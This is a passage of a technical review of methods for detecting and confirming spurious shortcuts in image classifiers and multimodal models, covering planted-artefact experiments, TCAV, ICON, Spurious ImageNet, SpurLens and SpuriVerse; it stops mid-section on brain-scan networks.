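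Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find than natural ones. A planted tag looks much the same in every image and is irrelevant to the task by design, whereas the water behind a waterbird varies between images and appears with reeds, a horizon and a certain kind of light. The experimenters also know which concept to test, which an auditor usually doesn't. Missing a planted tag is therefore a bad sign for a method's use on natural shortcuts, but finding one is only weak evidence that the method will work on them. These experiments also can't show how common natural shortcuts are.

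### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted three artefacts: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays (12,282 training images), grading arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778 training images), and recognising ten breeds of dog. In the hand X-rays, the artefact marked the pre-puberty class.

They used the spurious score described in the first section to confirm whether each network relied on the shortcut, calling networks above 0.85 "spurious" and those below 0.1 "normal". These cutoffs make the right answer clear, but they leave out networks in between, such as one that changes its answer for 40 percent of images when a tag appears. Many natural shortcuts may be of about that strength.

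The researchers then compared explanations of the two kinds of network using three measures of similarity:

- **Known spurious signal detection** compares the spurious network's explanation of an image containing the artefact with the correct explanation, in which only the artefact matters. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the two networks' explanations of images *without* the artefact. If they look alike, nothing would alert a user who doesn't know about the artefact, so a high value is bad.
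- **False alarm** compares the two networks' explanations of images *with* the artefact. If they look alike, the method may flag the artefact even for a network that ignores it, so a high value is again bad.

The similarity score for heatmaps is 1 when two images are identical. On the hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for detecting the known tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. The method that did best on the tag also had the highest false-alarm value, at 0.68.

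The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. With the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. By the definition above, heatmaps this different should have alerted the user. But two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might also produce different heatmaps, and the published scores include no such baseline.

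### TCAV and the artefact that nobody names

Adebayo and colleagues applied TCAV to the hand X-rays, using as concepts the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. They compared sets of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

| Artefact | Artefact tested as a concept | Only hand parts tested |
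|---|---|---|
| Tag | Detected | No warning |
| Stripes | Detected | No warning |
| Blur | Missed | No warning |

The last column reflects the fact that TCAV tests one concept at a time. A network can learn to use a tag without changing how it responds to wrists, so the wrist score doesn't show whether the network uses the tag. The test found no difference, but it may have missed a small one because there were so few concepts. A user looking at the same scores would probably not have noticed anything either.

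The paper also concludes that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but the evidence for this is weaker. The printed test result shows no difference between the normal and spurious networks. Under the definition of the measure, that would suggest more false alarms, but the paper takes it as evidence of fewer. A separate comparison of average scores did indicate that the normal networks did not rely on the artefacts, so the conclusion may still be right.

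Automatic concept discovery would not reliably solve the naming problem. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of ACE, it isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. ACE uses 50 images of a class, so 25 percent would give about a dozen segments of the tag. That might be enough to form a group, but it is a poor rate for an artefact that is easy to see. (The paper's experiment with human participants appears under user studies below.)

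These networks relied on an artefact either heavily or hardly at all, so the experiment can't show whether TCAV ranks concepts correctly when reliance varies by degree. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this without planting an artefact. They blacked out the region showing a concept, measured the change in the predicted probability of a class, and averaged that change over 100 images. On three networks, the rank correlation between this average and the TCAV scores was between 0.19 and 0.32 for celebrity portraits and between 0.03 and 0.12 for everyday scenes.

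Those are weak correlations, though blacking out a region is an imperfect standard. Hiding a smile also hides lipstick, and a black patch is unusual on a face. TCAV also counts the signs of derivatives rather than their size, so there was little reason to expect it to agree closely with the standard. Tokas and colleagues report that their method agreed best, but it also works by hiding concepts and measuring the change in output. They acknowledge that this similarity might favour it.

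### Explainer Divergence Scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the three similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across types of explanation. They tested the measures on artificial heatmaps for a network that used a planted stripe to tell hearts from ovals. In this test, the three measures barely distinguished ideal heatmaps (1.000, 0.991 and 0.990) from pure noise (0.965, 0.996 and 0.996).

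They instead train a classifier to recognise spurious networks from explanations. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The *explainer divergence score* is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

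The idea comes from information theory. With a perfect classifier, the average error measured in bits would be

loss = 1 − D(explanations of normal networks, explanations of spurious networks)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of this ideal for the loss to be a useful estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

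These experiments tested heatmaps, lists of influential training examples, and a method that reads concepts from the activations. The images were simple shapes from two artificial datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. Each cell below gives the score on all images, followed by the score on images that had no artefact and came from classes the artefact did not mark.

| Dataset and artefact | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
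|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.56 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.64 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

The most surprising result is the second number for heatmaps on 3dshapes. The classifier almost always recognised a spurious network from a heatmap of an unaffected image, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that identified the network as spurious. Concepts did worst in five of the six rows.

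This counters the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unnamed shortcut, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find such a shortcut. The classifier learned from 70 correctly labelled networks with the same artefact, whereas an auditor normally has one network and no labels. An auditor who could train 70 networks with the right artefact would already know what to look for. It would be more convincing to train the classifier on networks that rely on a stripe and test it on networks that rely on a square. The classifier might also be detecting some other effect of training on altered images rather than the shortcut.

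The reply changes little for concept methods. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.53 to 0.65 on images without the artefact. Combining the explanations of many images might give an auditor a clearer answer, but only if the errors differed from image to image. The experiment also used a concept method other than TCAV, so it doesn't overturn the finding that TCAV gives no useful warning about a concept missing from its list.

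### When one concept stands in for another

An auditor who names the right concept can still get a false alarm if the concept's detector responds to something else. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied how this happens in networks trained to report which concepts an image contains. They generated pictures containing two to four shapes from six types, and controlled how often two of the types appeared together.

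One pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). The network recognised the torus well at every level of correlation. For the icosphere, accuracy on uncorrelated test images began to drop at a correlation of about 0.9, and at lower correlations with less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5 percent for the torus and 43.1 percent for the icosphere.

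The accuracy, though below 50 percent, is close to what a detector relying on the torus alone would achieve. If the shapes in each test picture are all different, and pictures with two, three and four shapes are equally common, a detector that answered "icosphere" whenever it found a torus would be right 44 percent of the time. The network had apparently learned to recognise the torus and used it to report both shapes.

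Other pairs gave different results. With cubes and spheres, accuracy fell to 66.1 percent for cubes and 78.4 percent for spheres. Sometimes accuracy also fell for a third shape. When cubes always appeared with tori, it fell to 44.0 percent for cubes and to 77.2 percent for cylinders, which were not part of the pair. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the network no longer learned visual features that cubes and cylinders normally share. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy for cylinders by 21.1 percentage points.

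None of this is visible on ordinary test data, which contains the same correlations as the training data. The researchers propose three other checks:

- Remove the concept from the image and see whether the detector stops reporting it.
- Check whether the most important point in a heatmap falls on the concept.
- Compare accuracy on images where the two concepts agree (both present or both absent) with accuracy on images where only one is present.

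All three methods exposed the weak icosphere detector at a correlation of 0.89, but their results can conflict on real photographs. On German traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. The accuracy comparison suggested that the network had learned "1" properly and "2" less well, but erasing the 1 from an image barely changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both. In a photograph of a bird, the network still confidently predicted features of the bill after the researchers erased the bill, and it still predicted some of them after they erased the whole head.

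These networks learned concepts directly from labels. A linear probe on an existing network has a similar problem, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed with deliberately misaligned vectors. An ordinary probe beat guessing by 31 points of accuracy, and a probe trained on false positives beat guessing by 24 points, even though none of its training images were labelled as containing the concept.

In a further test, they cut out the objects and pasted them onto random backgrounds. They also measured how much of the evidence for each concept came from inside the object's outline. The table shows the results for three ways of making a concept vector:

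| How the vector is made | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Share of evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Matching the object's outline | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

The first two methods did little better than guessing once the background no longer helped. Pasted images look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop. But the probes trained to match outlines lost only 4 points on the same kind of image, which suggests most of the drop came from the backgrounds. The paper's maps of the evidence for "building" often highlighted the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph.

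More training data helps a linear classifier but not a difference of means. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the misaligned vector from the ordinary one. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

**v**_corrected = **v**_ordinary − (**v**_misaligned · **v**_ordinary) **v**_misaligned

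At the average cosine similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes 0.62², or 38 percent, of the ordinary vector's squared length. Generated images for the corrected "car" vector showed less road and vegetation. But an image mistaken for a horse may contain a cow, which has legs and a mane-like outline that the probe can use, so the subtraction could also remove features that belong to horses.

### ICON: dividing a layer's variance among concepts

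Rane and colleagues argue that these false alarms come from scoring each concept separately. Their method, ICON ("independent canonical concepts"), considers all the labelled concepts and the class label (the *outcome*) together, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains.

The calculation starts with two tables that have one row per auditing image. Table **H** holds the layer's activations, and table **C** holds the concept labels and the outcome. After standardising every column, ICON proceeds as follows:

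1. It finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, it chooses weights **u** and **v**, each of length 1, to maximise the covariance of **Hu** and **Cv**. This technique is called *partial least squares*. The concept weights might be 0.8 for "lens" and 0.6 for "melanoma".
2. It subtracts what this pair of sums accounts for from both tables and repeats the search on the remainder. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance.
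3. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by their squared weights. It then uses them to predict the activation sum **Hu**, adding one concept at a time in that order, and credits each concept with the extra variance it explains.
4. It converts these credits into shares of the whole layer's variance and adds them up across the pairs.

The credits and the remainder always add up to the whole:

sum of concept shares + outcome share + unexplained share = 1

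The *unexplained share* is a useful addition to a list of probe scores, which doesn't show when an important concept is missing. But a large unexplained share has several possible causes, and ICON cannot distinguish between them. The network may rely on an unlisted shortcut, the layer may encode a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture, or the variation may be harmless detail, such as differences in skin texture.

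Rane and colleagues show the results as a stack of horizontal bars, one per layer, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each colour represents a concept, and black represents the unexplained share. A concept that affects the output should remain visible up to the top, while one that the network only encodes should fade along the way.

A lens's share can rise even when its own contribution doesn't, because every bar has the same length however much the activations vary. For example, if a lens contributes 1 unit of variance in each of two layers, but everything else falls from 9 units in the first to 1 in the second, the lens's share rises from 10 to 50 percent.

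### Which concept gets the shared variance

When two concepts overlap, the data alone can't determine which one to credit for their shared variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON settles this by convention, assigning the shared part to the concept with the larger weight. They chose this rule to reduce false alarms.

A small example shows what the rule gains and what it can hide. Suppose grass and people have a correlation of 0.8 in the auditing images, and a layer has a single activation. In one network, the activation equals the standardised value for grass. In another, it equals 0.6 × grass + 0.4 × person. Leaving out the outcome for simplicity, here is the share of variance that four methods would give each concept:

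| Method | First network: grass | First network: person | Second network: grass | Second network: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Only what the other concept can't explain | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| ICON | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

ICON is exactly right about the first network, where scoring each concept alone would wrongly flag people as a shortcut. In the second network, the weight on people is two-thirds of the weight on grass, but ICON attributes only 6 percent of the variance to people. An auditor who concluded from this that people hardly matter would be wrong, and removing grass from the photographs would still leave the network using people as a shortcut.

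Variance shared by a concept and the outcome can likewise be attributed to the outcome. This helps when a concept is only a by-product of the class. But if a tag appears on nearly every X-ray of a young child in the auditing data, the tag and the class label are almost interchangeable. ICON could then attribute variance to "young child" that comes from the tag, making the shortcut look like a legitimate signal. An auditing dataset in which the tag and the class often occur separately would reduce this risk.

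### How ICON performed on simulated images

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws small artificial images from 16 adjustable attributes. Of the 100 concepts they defined, 15 affected the images, and two of these also affected the outcome, which made them possible shortcuts. The other 85 had no effect on the images, so their correct importance was zero, but 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. Because the researchers controlled the program, they could vary one concept at a time and measure its true share of each layer's variance.

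The experiments involved training 90 networks and giving each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). For example, if the true shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and a method estimates 0.5 and 0.5, the error is 0.3.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
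|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Next to last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

In the two hidden layers, ICON did clearly better than alternatives including linear probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard statistical measures. Much of its advantage came from ignoring irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times with probes, but by at most 20 percent with ICON.

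ICON also needed less data. Its error levelled off at about 250 images, while the closest competitor needed about 5,000 to match it at the next-to-last layer. (Probes and TCAV don't estimate shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale. The statistical measures are a fairer comparison.)

However, the simulation suited ICON's convention. The concepts that affected the images were independent, so when two concepts overlapped strongly, at most one of them affected the image. Giving all the shared credit to the stronger concept was therefore usually right. The simulation had no case like the second network above, where two overlapping concepts both matter.

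The hidden-layer results also do not show how much the network relies on a concept for its prediction. Two layers before the output, concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome accounted for 72 to 84 percent of the true importance. At the output, this fell to 1 or 2 percent. A concept can therefore correctly receive a large share of the importance in a hidden layer while having almost no effect on the prediction. Importance comes closest to reliance at the output layer, where ICON was no better than the best standard method.

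### Lenses and timestamps on skin lesions

The skin-lesion experiment introduced in the first section tested ICON on real photographs. Rane and colleagues trained ten networks, inserting the microscope lens into 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma images in steps of 10 percentage points. They measured how much each network relied on the lens by comparing its accuracy on test images with and without inserted lenses. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points at the 10 percent level to 7.0 points at 90 percent.

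These differences look small partly because the accuracy is an average over nine diagnostic classes, and the lens marked only melanoma. In the network trained at the 40 percent level, the difference was about 1.3 points. If all of it came from melanoma, the lens would have raised the network's recognition rate for melanoma by about 12 points.

The researchers then ran three tests with ICON, linear probes and two versions of TCAV. To make the scores comparable, they divided each score by the total across all artefacts and classes.

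| Test | Correct result | ICON | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained with more and more lenses | Lens score rises | Rose from about 0 to 43% at the output | Less clear separation between networks |
| Clean network, with the lens increasingly tied to melanoma in the auditing data | Lens score stays at 0 | Below 1% | Probe rose to as much as 12%; both TCAV versions stayed high |
| Lens-reliant network, with a timestamp increasingly tied to the lens in the auditing data | Timestamp score stays at 0 | Below 1% | Probe rose with the correlation; one TCAV version stayed near 9%, the other swung between 0.5% and 11% |

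In the last two rows, the training data did not contain the artefact, and ICON's score for it stayed close to zero even at correlations of about 0.95. This is strong evidence that ICON is robust against false alarms caused by the auditing data.

Dividing by the total removes the unexplained share from the comparison. Before this step, the nine artefacts and nine classes left about 80 percent or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer. At the output, they left about 55 percent unexplained in the clean network and 42 percent in the network trained at the 40 percent level. A coloured bar that fills the whole width can therefore represent only a fifth of the layer's variance, so an auditor should look first at the version with the black segment.

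The experiment also leaves out the case in which ICON's convention is most likely to cause a miss, where a network has learned the lens and is audited on images in which the lens nearly always indicates melanoma. ICON might then credit the diagnosis with variance that comes from the lens. An auditor who reuses held-out images from the original dataset could easily be in this position. To test whether ICON detects a learned lens, the researchers used auditing data in which the lens had a correlation of only 0.30 with melanoma. They raised the correlation to 0.94 only for the clean network, where the correct answer was zero.

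## Audits of image and multimodal models

When nobody has planted a shortcut, an auditor has no known shortcut to check findings against, so they must find a suspect cue and then show separately that the model relies on it.

### Graffiti, feeders and ImageNet classifiers

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for cues that can trigger a class prediction on their own, which they call *harmful*. A bird feeder is harmful in this sense if it makes a classifier answer "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture, but not if it only makes the classifier a little more confident about a real hummingbird.

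They started from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 network. For each class, they multiplied every activation by its weight for that class, then found the directions along which these products varied most among the class's training images. This splits the class score exactly:

class score = component 1 + component 2 + … + constant

For each class, a person looked at ten components, each illustrated by five training images, heatmaps, and a picture generated to maximise the component. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained. One component for "hummingbird" responded to feeders, which are visible in about 15 percent of the training photographs.

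To confirm a cue, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained it but no object from the class. They sorted the 9 million OpenImages photographs by component and kept those that four different classifiers all assigned to the class. This left 179 photographs for "freight car", where the cue was graffiti, and 77 for "hummingbird". Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers, so they added pictures of feeders from Flickr. In two of their examples, a bee sat on the feeder and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

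These photographs are good evidence that the classifiers rely on such cues, because they are real and contain no masks or pasted objects. But the researchers kept only photographs that fooled the classifiers, so the results don't show how often a classifier would mistake graffiti on a random wall for a freight car. The circuit plot in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* later revealed the graffiti and feeder cues through a different method.

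The feeder would also be hard to notice in ordinary testing, because a test set made of ImageNet classes would not include photographs of an empty feeder. Water jets, by contrast, appear with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, so they cause visible errors when classifiers label fountains as fireboats.

### Do later classifiers still rely on these cues?

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the cues into a test called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each that show the cue without the class object. The score is an AUC, here the chance that a model assigns the class a higher probability for a photograph of that class than for a cue-only photograph.

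| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 used to find the cues | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 87.1 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then 1,000 classes | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 2 billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 88.2 | 0.912 |
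| EVA-G CLIP | Mixed large collections, then ImageNet | 89.8 | 0.919 |

More training data helped ConvNeXt-L, probably in part because the larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders. Training on billions of captioned images did no better than training on the larger ImageNet. Some of the improvement down the table may also come from how the researchers chose the photographs. Each photograph had to fool at least two of four classifiers, including the ResNet50 in the first row and a smaller ConvNeXt, which puts those networks and their close relatives at a disadvantage.

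An AUC also depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a classifier gave every image of an empty feeder a 90 percent probability of showing a hummingbird, and every image of a hummingbird 95 percent, its AUC would be a perfect 1.0.

### SpurLens: comparing photographs with and without a cue

Multimodal language models answer questions about images, so an auditor can simply ask whether an object is there. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for cues that change the answer:

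1. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target object. For a fire hydrant, one might be a road.
2. Further questions to GPT-4 remove proposals that are part of the object, nearly inseparable from it, or hard to locate in an image, such as sunlight.
3. An object detector called OWLv2 scores every photograph for each remaining cue, which gives one ranking per cue.
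4. The model under audit sees the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?"
5. The cue with the largest gap between the two ends becomes the result for that object.

The gap is

gap = (share of "yes" answers with the cue) − (share of "yes" answers without it)

Hosseini and colleagues measured it separately on photographs that contain the object and photographs that don't. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged over the objects.

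| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

All five models missed more objects without the cue and reported more absent objects with it. For LLaVA, the strongest cue for the target "bird" was again a feeder.

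Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest of the five models. Its recognition gap was smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but larger on 100 ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the gaps to compare models directly, and the method picks a different cue for each model.

### What the SpurLens gaps measure

To check the detector, Hosseini and colleagues had people label the cues for 20 object-cue pairs, then recalculated the gaps from those labels. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.988. The detector therefore sorts photographs much as a person would, but this doesn't show that the cue itself causes the gap. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or more hidden than one on a road, and human labels for "road" wouldn't remove those differences.

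The photographs without the object avoid this problem, since they have no hydrant that could be hard to see, but a street scene may contain a hydrant that nobody labelled. The researchers dropped three COCO objects for this reason. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so some of the answers counted as false there could be correct.

Choosing the largest of many gaps also overstates its size. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90 percent of photographs whatever surrounds it, and 20 cues pass the filters. With 100 photographs at each end, the largest of the 20 gaps would average about 8 points by chance if the cues were independent. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of a real signal, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps entirely, but the gaps in the table are probably too large. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs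 and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this bias.

They also looked for the source of the bias by training simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part of a multimodal model that processes the image. These classifiers showed a gap of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same classes, which suggests that the encoder contributes to the bias. The classifiers could also have learned a shortcut from their own training photographs, but the gap persisted for nearly all classes when the researchers varied that training data.

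The older benchmarks are less informative about these models, which never trained on the skewed data. Qwen2-VL correctly recognised 96.6 percent of blond men in CelebA, compared with 41.1 percent for the standard classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues. On Waterbirds, however, it recognised 96.0 percent of landbirds on land but only 64.0 percent of those on water.

### SpuriVerse: starting from wrong answers

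SpurLens can only test cues that GPT-4 proposes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the errors GPT-4o made on multiple-choice questions about images, 11,225 out of 55,911. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as ones a spurious cue could explain, and human reviewers agreed on 194 of those. One example is a photograph of someone holding an umbrella on a sunny day, where the umbrella could lead a model to answer "rainy".

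For each of the 194 cues, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the question and correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cues whose removal raised accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

That threshold is only three images out of ten. If a model was right half the time, a cue with no effect would pass about 13 percent of the time. With three independent models, it would pass on at least one about 35 percent of the time. In fact, 64 percent of candidates passed, so many of the cues must be real, but some of the 124 are probably false alarms.

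Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated images with the cue | Random other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
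| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's score in the first column is low by design, because the questions are ones it had answered wrongly. The questions were not chosen this way for the other models, which still did worse than guessing, and this suggests that the same images mislead many models. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to the cues, but the random questions may also be easier. A fairer test would compare images with and without the cue for the same question.

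Not all of the 124 are spurious associations in the sense used here. The largest category (37.1 percent) is "visual predominance", where a model describes the most prominent figure instead of the one in the question. Another category includes mistaking a mannequin for a person, which may be an ordinary recognition error because the two look alike. The second-largest category, objects that usually occur together (33.1 percent), fits the definition much better.

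Warning a model about misleading cues helped in one audit but did little in the other. In SpuriVerse, Llama-3.2's accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.5 to 50.0 percent when the prompt asked it to identify spurious features before answering. When Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue in the prompt, Llama-3.2's recognition gap fell only from 10.4 to 9.6 points.

### Audits from 2026

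Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, audited models that rank images by how well they match some text. This kind of task has no wrong answers to start from. Their method captions every image, extracts attributes such as "smiling" from the captions, and compares the top-ranked images with the whole collection:

over-representation = (share of top-ranked images with the attribute) − (share of all images with it)

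For the query "good", the model AIMv2 ranked smiling faces too highly. For "person", it over-represented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points in one collection of faces and by 16.8 points in another. Across five models, 15 over- or under-represented attributes appeared in both collections, and 14 of them shifted in the same direction. Some shifts nearly disappeared between collections, such as one model's preference for shirts, which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

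Parent and colleagues prove that a poor captioning model won't reverse the direction of a shift on average, as long as it detects the attribute better than chance. If it mentions a smile for 80 percent of smiling faces and 10 percent of others, a true shift of 20 points is measured as 14. The proof assumes that these error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. If half the faces are smiling both among the top-ranked images and overall, but the captioner detects 90 percent of smiles in the top-ranked images and 70 percent overall, the captions show a 10-point shift that doesn't exist. Even a correctly measured shift doesn't show that the model responds to smiling itself.

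Other benchmarks change the image itself. *ReactBench* (2026) describes models that report an object after it has been edited out, because such scenes usually contain it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) shows models an original image beside an altered one. In several domains, the models still often gave the usual answer for that kind of object instead of describing the change. These errors can come from expectations in the model's language component as well as from visual cues. Hosseini and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2-VL reported COCO objects in 5.5 percent of its answers about black images.

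### A feature for hands in an object detector

Examining a model's internal features can suggest cues that nobody thought of. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description. They examined the 64 image regions that activated each feature most. One feature, which responded to hands, was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, including some cases where the object was absent or unclear.

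The researchers suggest that the detector might use hands as a shortcut. This is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the feature and the predictions occur together. Ablating the feature and counting how many phones the detector still reports in empty hands would test the hypothesis directly, and BlueGlass includes tools for such interventions.

Models trained on medical images need these audits because they are well documented to learn shortcuts. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work on COVID-19 classifiers that had learned how hospitals took their X-rays instead of signs of the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) automates part of the review by having AI agents rate sparse autoencoder features from chest X-rays on a scale from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). Chest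 drains count as spurious because doctors insert them after finding a collapsed lung.

### Four ways to confirm a suspected shortcut

**Matched images**, which differ only in the cue, most directly test whether a model relies on it, but they are hard to make. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes many failed attempts to generate unambiguous altered images, and suggests that image generators also tend to produce familiar combinations. For example, a generator may add a hand even when the prompt asks for a phone without one.

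**Shifted test sets** change how often the cue appears with the class. If a classifier relies on grass to recognise dogs, it should do worse on a test set where most of the dogs are indoors. But indoor photographs are also darker, which could also lower accuracy, so the auditor needs a control set that matches the test set in everything except the association.

**Retraining on balanced data** tests whether a network can still do the task when the cue no longer helps. The auditor selects training images so that grass is equally common with dogs and cats, trains a new network and compares its accuracy with the original's. A large drop suggests that the original network depended on grass, but balancing usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set also lowers accuracy.

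**Conditional independence tests** need no new images or training. They ask whether the prediction still varies with the cue among images of the same class. If it doesn't, then

P(prediction | class, cue) = P(prediction | class)

Suppose 90 of 100 dog photographs and 10 of 100 cat photographs show grass. A network that ignores grass gives every dog a "dog" score of 0.9 and every cat a score of 0.1. The average score is then 0.82 for photographs with grass and 0.18 for those without, so the network appears to rely heavily on grass. Comparing only dog photographs removes this effect, because their average is 0.9 with or without grass. The comparison within one class can still mislead if grass tends to appear with something the auditor didn't record, such as better light.

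### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues used three of these tests to follow up on ICON audits of two networks that read brain scans. Both audits covered 30 concepts, including sex, income and scanner settings.

The first network classified middle-aged and older people as binge drinkers or not with 60.0 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ICON attributed more of the output to sex than to any other concept, and almost nothing to drinking after accounting for sex. Linear probes also ranked sex highly, along with body mass index, past addiction and drinking, so their results don't show whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

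When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent. A calculation supports their conclusion. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23. If both groups and both sexes are equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61 percent of the time ((1 + 0.23) ÷ 2), and the network did no better.

The remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak sign of drinking or from another shortcut. The retrained network also had less training data. Training on a random sample of the same size, with the correlation left in, would show how much of the fall came from having less data.

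The second network estimated a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the difference between this estimate and the true age reveals unusually fast brain ageing, which wouldn't work if the network were reading age from scanner settings or social circumstances. ICON attributed about 77 percent of the output's variance to age and less than 1 percent to the other concepts it credited. The probes ranked many more concepts highly. To settle the disagreement, Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, apart from age, and ran two tests on the eight that resulted:

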